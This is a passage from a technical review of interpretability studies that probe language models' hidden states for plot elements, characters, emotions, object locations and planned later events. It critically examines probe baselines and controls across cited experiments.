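Such training texts should also vary the order in which they present events. *CausalNTP* (2026) examines models trained on samples from a known causal world, with causes placed either before or after their effects. Neither order was enough for the models to learn the causal relations through ordinary next-token training, and they performed worse when the test order differed from the training order. A model trained only on stories told in chronological order might similarly struggle with flashbacks.

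### From artificial worlds to human fiction

The Othello edits show that next-token training can lead a network to compute facts its text never states, and to use them. A language model could therefore, in principle, do the same with a plot. Whether it does probably depends on the fact. If princesses in the training stories always end up in the castle, the word "princess" predicts the castle as well as a record of her movements would, just as the square predicted the colour in the simplest version of Othello.

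Human authors also resemble championship Othello players more than players who move at random. They seldom write scenes in which someone carries a ball from room to room for no reason, although such scenes would best show that a carried object moves with its carrier. Human fiction is vastly larger and more varied than a collection of Othello games, which may make up for the lack of such scenes.

The rules of stories also vary by genre. A dead character stays dead in most detective stories but may return in a fairy tale. *MetaOthello* (2026) explores a simple version of this problem by training one model on several sets of rules under which the same moves produce different boards. Brodjian and colleagues describe the model's board representation as largely shared across rule sets, because they could use probes trained on one set to change the model's play under another.

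Some of the tests need changing before they can apply to stories. In Othello, the current board and the player to move determine which moves are legal, regardless of the earlier moves. In a story, earlier events can still affect what happens next, even if they leave everything in the same place. Suppose Mary takes the ball in one version and Ann takes it in another, and it ends up in the same garden in both. Tom will later accuse Mary in the first version and Ann in the second. A model that allows different continuations for these two stories is not making a mistake, so a fair test would compare only its answers about where the ball is.

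Control over training data is the hardest part of these experiments to replace. Jin and Rinard know which of the robot's states the training texts revealed, and can construct an alternative world that would have produced different text. They acknowledge that this is difficult outside artificial settings. For a model trained on human fiction, researchers can still write new stories whose facts they know. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) generates such stories from templates, some with invented words in place of the names of familiar objects. If a character carries a "blick" to the garden, a model can't rely on where blicks usually are, but its training data may still include thousands of stories with the same pattern.

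## Probes for plot elements, characters and emotional arcs

Researchers label the characters, events or moods in a story and test whether a probe can predict the labels from a model's hidden states. Some of these probes are more than 90% accurate. Whether this is evidence that the model represents narrative structure depends on how well the story's wording alone predicts the same labels.

### How a linear probe works

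Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states carry the location of the ball. She runs the model on many stories, saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer of each one, and records the correct label, "kitchen" or "garden". The probe has a list of weights W_c and a constant b_c for each label c. To score a label, it multiplies each number in the hidden state x by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

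P(c | x) = exp(W_c · x + b_c) / Σ exp(W_k · x + b_k),

where the sum runs over all labels k. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels, and the researcher then scores it on stories she has held back. The probe is linear because it only adds up weighted numbers. It can't, for example, respond to one number only when another is high, so it has less scope to work out the answer by itself.

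Accuracy is the share of labels that the probe gets right. It can mislead when one label is very common, so researchers also report recall and precision for each label. Recall is the share of a label's true cases that the probe finds, and precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct.

### Random labels as a control

Even a linear probe can memorise. Most words in a test text also occur in the training text, so a probe that can detect "Mary" from a hidden state can output the label "Mary" usually had in training.

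*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can do by memorising. Its control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For instance, "ball" might always be 2, "garden" always 1 and "carried" always 2. The labels have nothing to do with grammar or meaning, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results in per cent for two probes that assigned words to 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model.

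| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

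The control score therefore depends partly on the hidden states, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection, after a new type of probe scored 74% on random labels even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong if a simpler property predicts nearly the same labels. If almost every mention of a character in a text is a name or a pronoun, a probe that detects names and pronouns will be accurate and selective without using any information about who the characters are.

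A good control therefore has to preserve the shortcut a probe is likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

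### Five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, applied a linear probe to the first five chapters of a Jane Austen novel. ChatGPT labelled 5,088 words and short phrases as character, time, space, causality or "others", and the researchers checked every label. They trained the probe on BERT's final-layer hidden states for a random 70% of them and tested it on the rest.

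| Label | Share of all tokens (%) | Test tokens | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 70.1 | 1,071 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Character | 23.1 | 353 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Time | 3.5 | 54 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Space | 2.7 | 41 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Causality | 0.5 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The probe trained on BERT's hidden states had an overall accuracy of 94%. A second probe, trained on random vectors instead, scored 47%. Bei and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

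The gap between the BERT probe's 94% and the random-vector probe's 47% makes the result look stronger than it is. A rule that labels every token "others" would score 70%. The random-vector probe did worse than this rule because training penalized a mistake on a causality token about 150 times as heavily as one on an "others" token, which pushed the probe to guess the rare labels. The random vectors also carried no information about the identity of each word. The BERT probe's higher score shows that BERT's hidden states contain information relevant to the labels, but a probe given only the identity of each word would have such information too.

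A better baseline would give each word its most common label from the training tokens, without using BERT. Bei and colleagues don't report this baseline. It might do very well, because the training and test tokens come from the same chapters and often from the same sentences, so a word like "Bennet" can appear in both sets. Training on three chapters and testing on the other two would be a harder test, and testing on another novel would be harder still.

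Part of speech is another likely shortcut. Pronouns and proper nouns make up 79% of the character tokens, and prepositions and similar words make up 43% of the space tokens. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling instructions partly created this link, and they leave a parts-of-speech-only baseline to future work.

The causality result is the weakest. The 25 causality tokens are only seven different words: "for" (11 times), "therefore" (6), "because" (3), "since" (2), and one each of "consequently", "thereby" and "so". The probe found six of the eight causality tokens in the test set and produced six false positives. The labels are also inconsistent. The "for" in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" is labeled as causality and the "for" in "What a fine thing for our girls" is not, though neither introduces a cause.

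Even a perfect score with every baseline in place would be weak evidence that the model represents the plot, because the labels record only what kind of thing a word refers to. Swapping Jane's and Elizabeth's names throughout the five chapters would change the plot without changing any label.

### Who did what to whom

Event roles are harder to probe for, since the same words can describe opposite events. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues tested four models trained only on word prediction: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B.

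The obvious shortcut here is plausibility. If a sentence mentions a boy, a ball and a kick, a reader can tell who did the kicking without using the grammar. Models are also sensitive to plausibility. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), five models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher, though they were less consistent in favoring a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny. Denning and colleagues removed this cue by using events in which either person could play either role.

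Their first experiment compared hidden states for 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with those for two variants. One variant put the sentence in the passive, which keeps the event the same, and the other swapped the two people, which reverses their roles. In all four models, the hidden state for the original sentence was closer to that of the swapped version than to that of the passive, whereas people rated the passive as more similar. This shows that grammar influences the hidden state as a whole more than roles do, but some part of it could still contain information about roles.

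The second experiment tested whether the models' hidden states carry information about who is giving. It used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical forms, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect, from the difference between two sentences' hidden states, whether the giver was the same in both. They trained it on ten forms and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed by learning one trick, such as looking for "by". Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%, but its results ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two forms the researchers held out.

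These low scores may understate what the hidden states contain, because a linear classifier is poorly suited to comparing two sentences. Suppose the hidden state's value along some direction is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if they have the same giver and either +2 or −2 if they don't, and no single cut-off separates 0 from both. Unless the sentences are ordered so that every nonzero difference has the same sign, the classifier could fail even though the roles are perfectly encoded. A probe trained to identify the giver in a single sentence would avoid this problem.

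Denning and colleagues did find clear role information elsewhere in BERT. A classifier was 79% accurate on the same comparisons when it used the weights from one attention head, a component that sets how much each token draws on the others. The researchers' nearest equivalent for people was 70%, the share whose similarity ratings followed the roles. So BERT does compute who did what to whom, but the experiment doesn't show whether this affects its predictions.

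The controls in this study are much better than those in the *Pride and Prejudice* study, and they rule out both plausibility and simple word-order rules as explanations. But the models it tested date from 2018 to 2023. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives models a puzzle in which Alice prepares food and consumes drinks, while Bob prepares drinks and consumes food. GPT-4o and several other large models struggle to identify what Bob prepares, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can.

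### The same plot in different words

An internal state that represents the plot should change little when someone retells the story in other words. *Story Embeddings* (Hatzel and Biemann, 2024) trains a model that turns a whole story into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives retellings of the same story similar embeddings. The same researchers had already built a dataset for this purpose, *Tell me again!* (2024), with 96,831 summaries of 29,505 stories.

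Character names are the main shortcut, because two summaries of one film usually name the same hero. Researchers can remove this cue by replacing the names with pseudonyms, as *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) does. Subject matter is harder to remove, because two summaries of a film about a submarine will both mention a submarine, however they are worded.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a harder task, in which a system must decide which of two stories is more similar to a third. Human annotators judged more than 1,000 such triples. A system can no longer succeed just by recognising two accounts of the same film, though stories with similar plots may still share a setting or a genre.

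Other tasks may not require embeddings that stay similar when a story is reworded. In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience* (2026), researchers trained embeddings on pairs of retellings and used the embeddings to find the most important sentences in a story. They also tried pairs made by encoding a single text twice while randomly switching off different parts of the network. These pairs worked well as a substitute, even though the wording in each pair was identical.

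All of these embeddings come from models trained specifically to compare stories. They show that a network can learn to extract something about plot from text, but an ordinary language model may not compute the same thing when it predicts the next word.

### Characters and their traits

Early work on characters used vectors for their names. *Temporal Embeddings and Transformer Models for Narrative Text Understanding* (2020) traces how these vectors move through the first six *Harry Potter* books and *Little Women*. Ron's and Hermione's vectors follow similar paths relative to Harry's. In the middle of *Little Women*, the vectors for the two sisters who leave home diverge from those for the two who stay.

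These patterns match the plots, but they may reflect only which words appear near each name, and the reported comparisons don't rule this out. Ron and Hermione are in many of the same scenes, and a sister who is away from home appears among different people and places. Such a vector could reflect how often two characters are together without indicating whether they are friends or enemies.

Bogdan and Lindsey study character traits in Qwen3-32B, a current type of model. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without stating it. George, for example, watches raindrops trace "unhurried paths down windowpanes" and collects smooth stones. The probes take the hidden states at the full stops as input. Bogdan and Lindsey kept each prompt entirely in the training set or the test set,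 much as de Langis and colleagues kept both versions of a story together for their coherence probe.

The probe identified a character's trait almost perfectly at the full stops in that character's own description. This is the less informative result, because Claude wrote all the descriptions and may use similar images whenever it has to suggest patience, for example. The probe could be detecting those images. Separating the prompts doesn't remove this cue.

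The probe could also identify the previous character's trait while the model was processing the next description. The words of the new description can't explain this, so the model must have carried information forward. The model also stored the current and previous characters' traits differently. The probe's weights for "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.11 across traits.

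The model used these two records for different purposes. It relied only on the record at each character's own description to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story is tall, although the same information was decodable from the next character's description. It used the record of the previous character to work out who came after whom.

### The emotional arc of a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked how mood changes over the course of a story. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short generated stories from the SimpleStories collection and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. In one story, a boy called Samuel falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls and recovers after the rescue.

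Next, the researchers ran the model on the stories without asking it any questions, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. On new stories, the probes' typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plainer account of the work by Goodfire, the company behind it, treats this accuracy as a reason to think that the ratings reflect what the model really believes.

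Emotional vocabulary is one shortcut that could explain much of the result. Samuel's story contains "cries for help", "scared and alone" and "cheered", and a program that counted such words might produce a similar curve. The paper doesn't report a word-counting baseline or the error from always guessing the average rating, so it is hard to tell how good an error of 0.09 is. The probes did nearly as well (0.11) on a deliberately miscellaneous set of concepts that included animals and magic.

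The other shortcut is position. Bigelow and colleagues found that the hidden states also encode how far the story has got. If most of the stories have trouble in the middle and a happy ending, a probe could predict part of the curve from the sentence number. Shuffling the ratings among sentences at the same position, as in the control for chains of reasoning, would test this.

Bigelow and colleagues do have causal evidence that the model uses something along a direction for happiness when it rates a story. Adding that direction to the hidden states raised the model's happiness ratings. The effects also spread to related emotions. For example, a push towards sadness raised the ratings for anger. When the researchers used the probe's own weights as the direction, they had to change several layers at once, because later layers cancelled out a change to a single layer.

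They also found that the distances between the six emotions in the model's ratings closely matched those in human ratings of emotion words (r = 0.93). Distances computed from its hidden states also correlated highly with the human ones. Such matches provide little evidence about how a model represents stories. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report a similar match for Claude in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, and they expect that a simple model given only the emotion words might show it too.

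The target is also limited, as Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge, because each rating applies to the whole story. When Samuel finds the creatures, they are terrified and he is thinking about how to free them, but a single score for fear doesn't show who is afraid.

### Characters' emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels that emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

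A direction found in this way could just detect words such as "sobbing". *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) limits this risk by instructing the model that writes the stories not to name the emotion or use any direct synonym, though words like "tears" could still reveal it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tests directions from each of two open models on stories written by the other, which guards against directions that depend on one model's writing style.

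Sofroniew and colleagues have a stricter test, in which only one digit of the prompt changes. A user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. In the model's later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active at the dangerous dose. Emotional vocabulary can't explain this, because the message is equally cheerful in both versions. The model must have combined the number with knowledge about the drug. Since the user feels fine, the direction seems to track how alarming the situation is, not the user's emotion.

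To test whether the model links emotions to particular people, the researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different things and a later sentence mentions both again. When the text mentioned a person again, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. A rule that repeats the most recent emotion word would not produce this pattern, so the result is better evidence about characters than a rating for the whole story.

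The emotion was active only some of the time. The model seemed to retrieve it when the text mentioned the person, which fits the suggestion by Brodjian and colleagues that a network able to look back at earlier text has less need for a running record. Sofroniew and colleagues still looked for a persistent record by training a probe on dialogues in which a speaker expresses an emotion, hides it or talks about something unrelated. The probe's accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing among 15 emotions.

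But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated this probe most strongly had little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Its high scores came from test dialogues written with the same prompts as the training dialogues. Similarly, Bei and colleagues' test words came from the same five chapters as their training words.

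## Reconstructing who is where: probes for the state of the story world

In a simulated story, the location of a football is a matter of fact, whereas readers can disagree about how sad a scene is. Researchers can therefore measure exactly how much of the story world's state a probe recovers from a model's hidden states. An influential early study recovered a good deal of it, but later researchers found that most of the study's cases were easy. In the newest study, which uses a sophisticated probe, most of the tracking seems to happen in the probe rather than in the model.

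### Beakers and a text adventure

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5 in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. Each model has one network that reads a whole text in both directions and another that writes a continuation.

Their first set of texts, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions such as "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1". The researchers trained the models to predict the next instruction, then froze them and trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's current contents. The probe used the hidden states at the words that introduce that beaker, such as "The first beaker has 2 green". Those words come before any instruction, but their hidden states can reflect later events because the network processes text in both directions.

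The second set came from TextWorld, a generator of text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. Here the probe classified statements such as "the key is in the chest" as true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of beakers in the first set, and of objects and pairs of objects in the second, for which the probe got every fact right.

| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
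|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Always giving the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The probe often failed to recover a whole situation. With T5, it got every beaker right in 14.3% of cases and every fact about a game right in 53.8%.

Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states. They ran the model on two texts with the same starting beakers, one describing the first beaker being drained and the other describing the second being drained. They then took the hidden states for the second beaker's description from the run where it was drained and copied them into the other run. If those states record a beaker's contents, the model should treat both beakers as empty, although neither text describes both being drained. T5's next instruction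 made sense for two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the unedited runs. For BART, the rate was 57.7%, compared with at most about 20% in the unedited runs.

Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalysed these results in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. In 62.7% of the Alchemy cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker ended up empty, often because of an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which is enough to determine the answer. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but only 3.1% of the rest.

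The 3.1% may exaggerate the failure, because the hard cases also require arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix. But the overall score of 75% is clearly a poor measure of tracking. TextWorld had a similar problem, because some facts were the same in every game. A rule that gave the most common answer from the training games scored 88.5%.

Kim and Schuster also object that the editing experiment only ever drained beakers, so it may show only that the word "drain" changes the model's representation of a beaker's description. They are right, although a change that makes the model treat a beaker as empty already encodes a small part of the story world's state. The experiment doesn't show that the hidden states would encode "two red" after someone poured out half the liquid.

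### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster then designed a test in which no single word reveals the answer. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". Objects such as books, rocks and brains have no usual box, and no operation simply empties a box. They also reported accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box being asked about, so that untouched boxes could not inflate the score.

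GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's initial contents. GPT-3.5 did better, listing a box's exact contents more than 25% of the time even after seven operations. It did worse when the text included operations that don't name the objects, such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". The original T5 became almost perfect on the standard version after training on the task itself. The same network trained only on the task mostly answered that the box was empty, so T5's earlier training on text had taught it something that helped.

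GPT-3.5's training data included a lot of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained its ability to track entities. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested the idea by comparing open models with versions that had received extra training on code. The extra code generally helped, though only a little in some of the smaller models. The best model scored 64.9% on boxes affected by at least one operation.

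Later models do better, but how much better depends on the task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 91.3% after one operation on the queried box to 57.3% after seven. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested whether models could track three people in a line who repeatedly swapped places. Without instructions to write out its reasoning, GPT-4o was at least 96% accurate about who stood to the left or right of whom after one to ten swaps. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to chance after two swaps.

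Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models and found that object tracking improved severalfold when models reasoned in writing before answering. But *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that even frontier models still get some object-tracking puzzles wrong on a benchmark that scatters each puzzle's sentences through long passages from books.

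Short stories in ordinary prose are much easier. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* uses stories in which someone tidies a room, moving up to four objects among bags, boxes and drawers. People with 40 seconds to read each story chose the right place 79.3% of the time. A model with 410 million parameters matched them, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect.

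This is less demanding than it sounds, because in the published examples the last sentence to mention an object also names the place where it ends up. A model could answer by looking up that sentence. None of the examples has a character move an object without the text mentioning it, the way Mary carries her ball outside.

### Mary and the football

Binwen Liu's *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* uses bAbI, a collection of simple generated stories in which objects sometimes move without being mentioned. Each story has four people, three objects and six rooms, and stories average 22 sentences in one part of the collection and 74 in the other. Liu ran the stories through Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and saved the hidden state from a middle layer at each sentence's full stop. The task was to recover the location of every object after every sentence.

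A linear probe that predicted object locations directly was 42.0% accurate. Liu therefore split the problem in two. One decoder predicted where each person was, and another predicted who held each object. A fixed rule then combined their predictions:

- If somebody holds the object, its location is that person's current location.
- If nobody holds it, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

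At the start of a story, every object's location is "unknown". Here is the rule applied to a short story about Mary.

| Sentence | Where Mary is | Who holds the football | Where the rule puts the football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden |
| Mary put down the football. | garden | nobody | garden |
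| Mary went to the office. | office | nobody | garden |

The third sentence doesn't mention the football, but the rule moves it because Mary is holding it. By the fifth sentence she has put it down, so it stays in the garden when she leaves.

The rule always gives the right answer if the two decoders do, so the results depend on how well they track people and holders. Liu used a small neural network for each and tried three ways of linking its predictions from one sentence to the next. The most elaborate scores a whole sequence of locations y₁, y₂, … for one person by

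score = Σ [uₜ(yₜ) + A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + Bₜ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)],

leaving out a term for the starting location. The first part, uₜ, measures how well a location fits the hidden state at the end of sentence t. The second, A, is a fixed score for each pair of successive locations, which can reward staying in the same place. The third, Bₜ, also scores pairs of locations, but the decoder calculates it afresh from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. The decoder then picks the sequence with the highest total.

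| Decoder | Object locations correct (%) | Whole stories correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for object locations | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| People and holders, using u only | 46.2 | 0.1 |
| People and holders, using u and A | 67.4 | 3.5 |
| People and holders, using u, A and B | 98.1 | 82.8 |

Predicting people and holders separately hardly helps if the decoder treats each sentence in isolation. A fixed bias toward no change helps more, but it doesn't let the decoder detect when somebody has moved. Accuracy approaches 100% only when the decoder can adjust this bias to the current sentence. B can then favour a move to the garden after "Mary went to the garden" and favour leaving Mary where she was after "John picked up the milk".

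The best sequence for a whole story can depend on later sentences, so Liu also tested a version that used only the text up to the current sentence. It was still 97.3% accurate, which means later sentences can't explain the accuracy.

### A decoder that does the model's work

To reach 98.1%, the decoder only needs to detect from each hidden state that, for example, Mary has just gone to the garden or John has just picked something up. It can then carry Mary's location forward until she moves again, and the fixed rule determines where the football is. So the hidden state at the end of a sentence may encode only what just changed, while the decoder accumulates the full record.

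Liu's control with the current sentence's input embeddings supports this. The decoder scored 98.5%, but the embeddings contain nothing about earlier sentences, so the decoder must have retained all of that information itself. This is an extreme case of the problem that Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect, in which the probe itself learns the task.

This control shows that the decoder would score about the same even if Qwen didn't keep track of the football. The 98.1% score is therefore not evidence either way, though without the control it would look like strong evidence of tracking.

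Liu repeated the experiment with four other models, and the results support the same conclusion. Accuracy ranged only from 97.2% to 98.7%. It was 98.0% for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 97.2% for the largest, which has 8 billion. If the decoder relied on the models' own tracking, we would expect better results from the hidden states of larger models, because larger models are usually better at answering questions about where things are.

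The simpler probes are better evidence about the model because they have no memory of earlier sentences. When the decoder treated each sentence in isolation, it located people with 50.9% accuracy. Suppose the hidden state contained only the current sentence, and that sentence gave one person's new location. A probe could locate that person but would have to guess among six rooms for the other three, so its accuracy would be about 38%. The actual baseline would be lower, because many sentences are about picking things up or putting them down.

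The gap between 38% and 50.9% may mean that the hidden state carries some information about earlier sentences. But this estimate is rough, because people's locations are often "unknown" early in a story, and a probe could raise its score by learning when to give that answer. Liu doesn't report how well the simple probes do on input embeddings, or how often the most common location is correct. The embedding result would be the most useful addition, since any advantage of hidden states over embeddings would have to come from context that the model had added.

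Liu didn't test an untrained model either. Even an untrained network mixes information from earlier words into its hidden states, so this control would show how much of a simple probe's success comes from training. In the Alchemy experiment, a probe on an untrained network was only about 10 points less accurate than the probes on BART and T5.

### Where the record could be

Liu's simple probes could do badly for several reasons. Qwen may store only the separate events, not a full record of who is where. It may store that record at tokens other than the full stop. Or it may compute the football's location only when a question or the next word of the story requires it.

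The beaker experiments make the second possibility plausible, since BART and T5 stored information about a beaker mainly at the words that introduced it. But most current models, including Qwen, process text only from left to right, so the hidden state at "football" in the second sentence about Mary can't reflect her walk to the garden in the third. A record of the football's new location would have to be at some later token, perhaps "garden" or the next mention of the football.

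Tang and colleagues tested these possibilities on the boxes task, with text that ended in a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama 13B, they trained one set of probes at the final "the" to predict which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the final phrase, and was almost 90% accurate. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. So by the end of the text, the model has information about the named box but little about the others.

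The 90% accuracy is partly an artefact. A box holds at most three objects and the text mentions many more, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would also be right most of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. The probe found 63% of the objects that were in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects it placed there were in the box (precision).

Tang and colleagues also looked for a record at earlier tokens. They trained probes at the box numbers in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", to predict what that box now contained. Recall was 29% and precision 13%. These low scores suggest that CodeLlama doesn't update a record of a box's contents as it reads. But the probes used only the last layer, where the model is preparing to predict the next token, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers.

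The model's mistakes are better evidence that it has no such record. Suppose Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the next instruction is "Remove the pill from Box 0". When asked what Box 3 contains, CodeLlama left out the pill in 56% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 27%. A model with a separate, up-to-date list for each box would not make this mistake. Tang and colleagues had predicted the error from the models' internal states. They found that the model marks the word "pill" as removed without tying the mark to a box, and later suppresses any mention of pills. Erasing the mark restored the pill to the answer in about three-quarters of the failures.

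Other experiments suggest that models can carry a state forward. In six open models, Dai and Fan replaced the hidden states of the last few items in one object-tracking text with those from another. The answer shifted towards the other text's state. If the model had only looked up separate events when asked, the edit should have transferred only those last few events, so the inserted hidden states seem to have included some summary of what came before. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that models trained to follow repeated rearrangements of a set of objects learn efficient methods for combining the rearrangements. This shows that the architecture can compute such states, but not that ordinary reading leads a model to do so.

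In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), off-the-shelf models read symbols from a random process with hidden states. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a running estimate of which state the process is in. Linear probes recovered this estimate throughout the sequence, and did better than probes trained on shuffled or random estimates. But in at least one process, the estimate was equivalent to the probabilities of the next symbol, so linear probing couldn't determine which of the two the model represented.

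These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues because different strategies suit the two tasks. In the random process, the running estimate can improve the prediction of every symbol. In the boxes task, the model needs a box's contents only when it reaches a question about that box, and every operation specifies the objects moved. The model can therefore wait until the question to retrieve the relevant operations through attention.

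Most of the words in a story don't depend on where the football is, so a model reading about Mary also gains little from keeping the football's location up to date. But looking up the location is harder than in the boxes task, because the model has to find who last picked up the football, whether she has put it down since, and where she was at the time. The football's move to the garden has to be inferred from a sentence that mentions only Mary going there.

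## Do models hold later events before they write them?

A model writing a story might settle on an event in advance and write towards it, or it might decide each event only when it gets there. The finished story can look the same either way. Suppose a model mentions a pond at the end of the garden, and ten sentences later Mary's ball rolls into it. The model may have put the pond there for the ball to roll into, or it may have added the pond as scenery and used it later.

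### Two conditions for planning

Researchers have often looked for plans by trying to decode later text from earlier hidden states. *ParaScopes* (2025), for example, tries to recover the topic of a paragraph that a model is about to start. Successful decoding shows that the later text is predictable at that point, but text can be predictable without being planned. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict the number several steps ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

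Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore use the term "latent planning" only for an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to write a particular word or concept later on, and not merely as the very next token. They call this forward planning.
2. It causes the model to write a lead-up that suits that word or concept. They call this backward planning.

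Their example of a representation that meets only the first condition comes from the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may compute "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the next word, "accountant".

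Information about later text can also be a by-product of predicting the current word. Wu, Morris and Levine, cited by Jung and colleagues, point out that whatever helps a model predict the current word may also help predict later ones. If Tom is angry, his anger affects the next word he speaks and also makes a quarrel likely. A probe could then use the model's information about his anger to predict the quarrel, even if the model doesn't represent the quarrel itself.

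### Predicting the next events of a story

Jung and colleagues looked for information about events in whole stories before the models wrote them. They gave four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and kept 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 main events, about 12 per story. It labelled 54.5% of them as changes inside a character, 25.8% as changes between characters (social events) and 58.1% as changes in the story's outside world. More than a third had more than one label.

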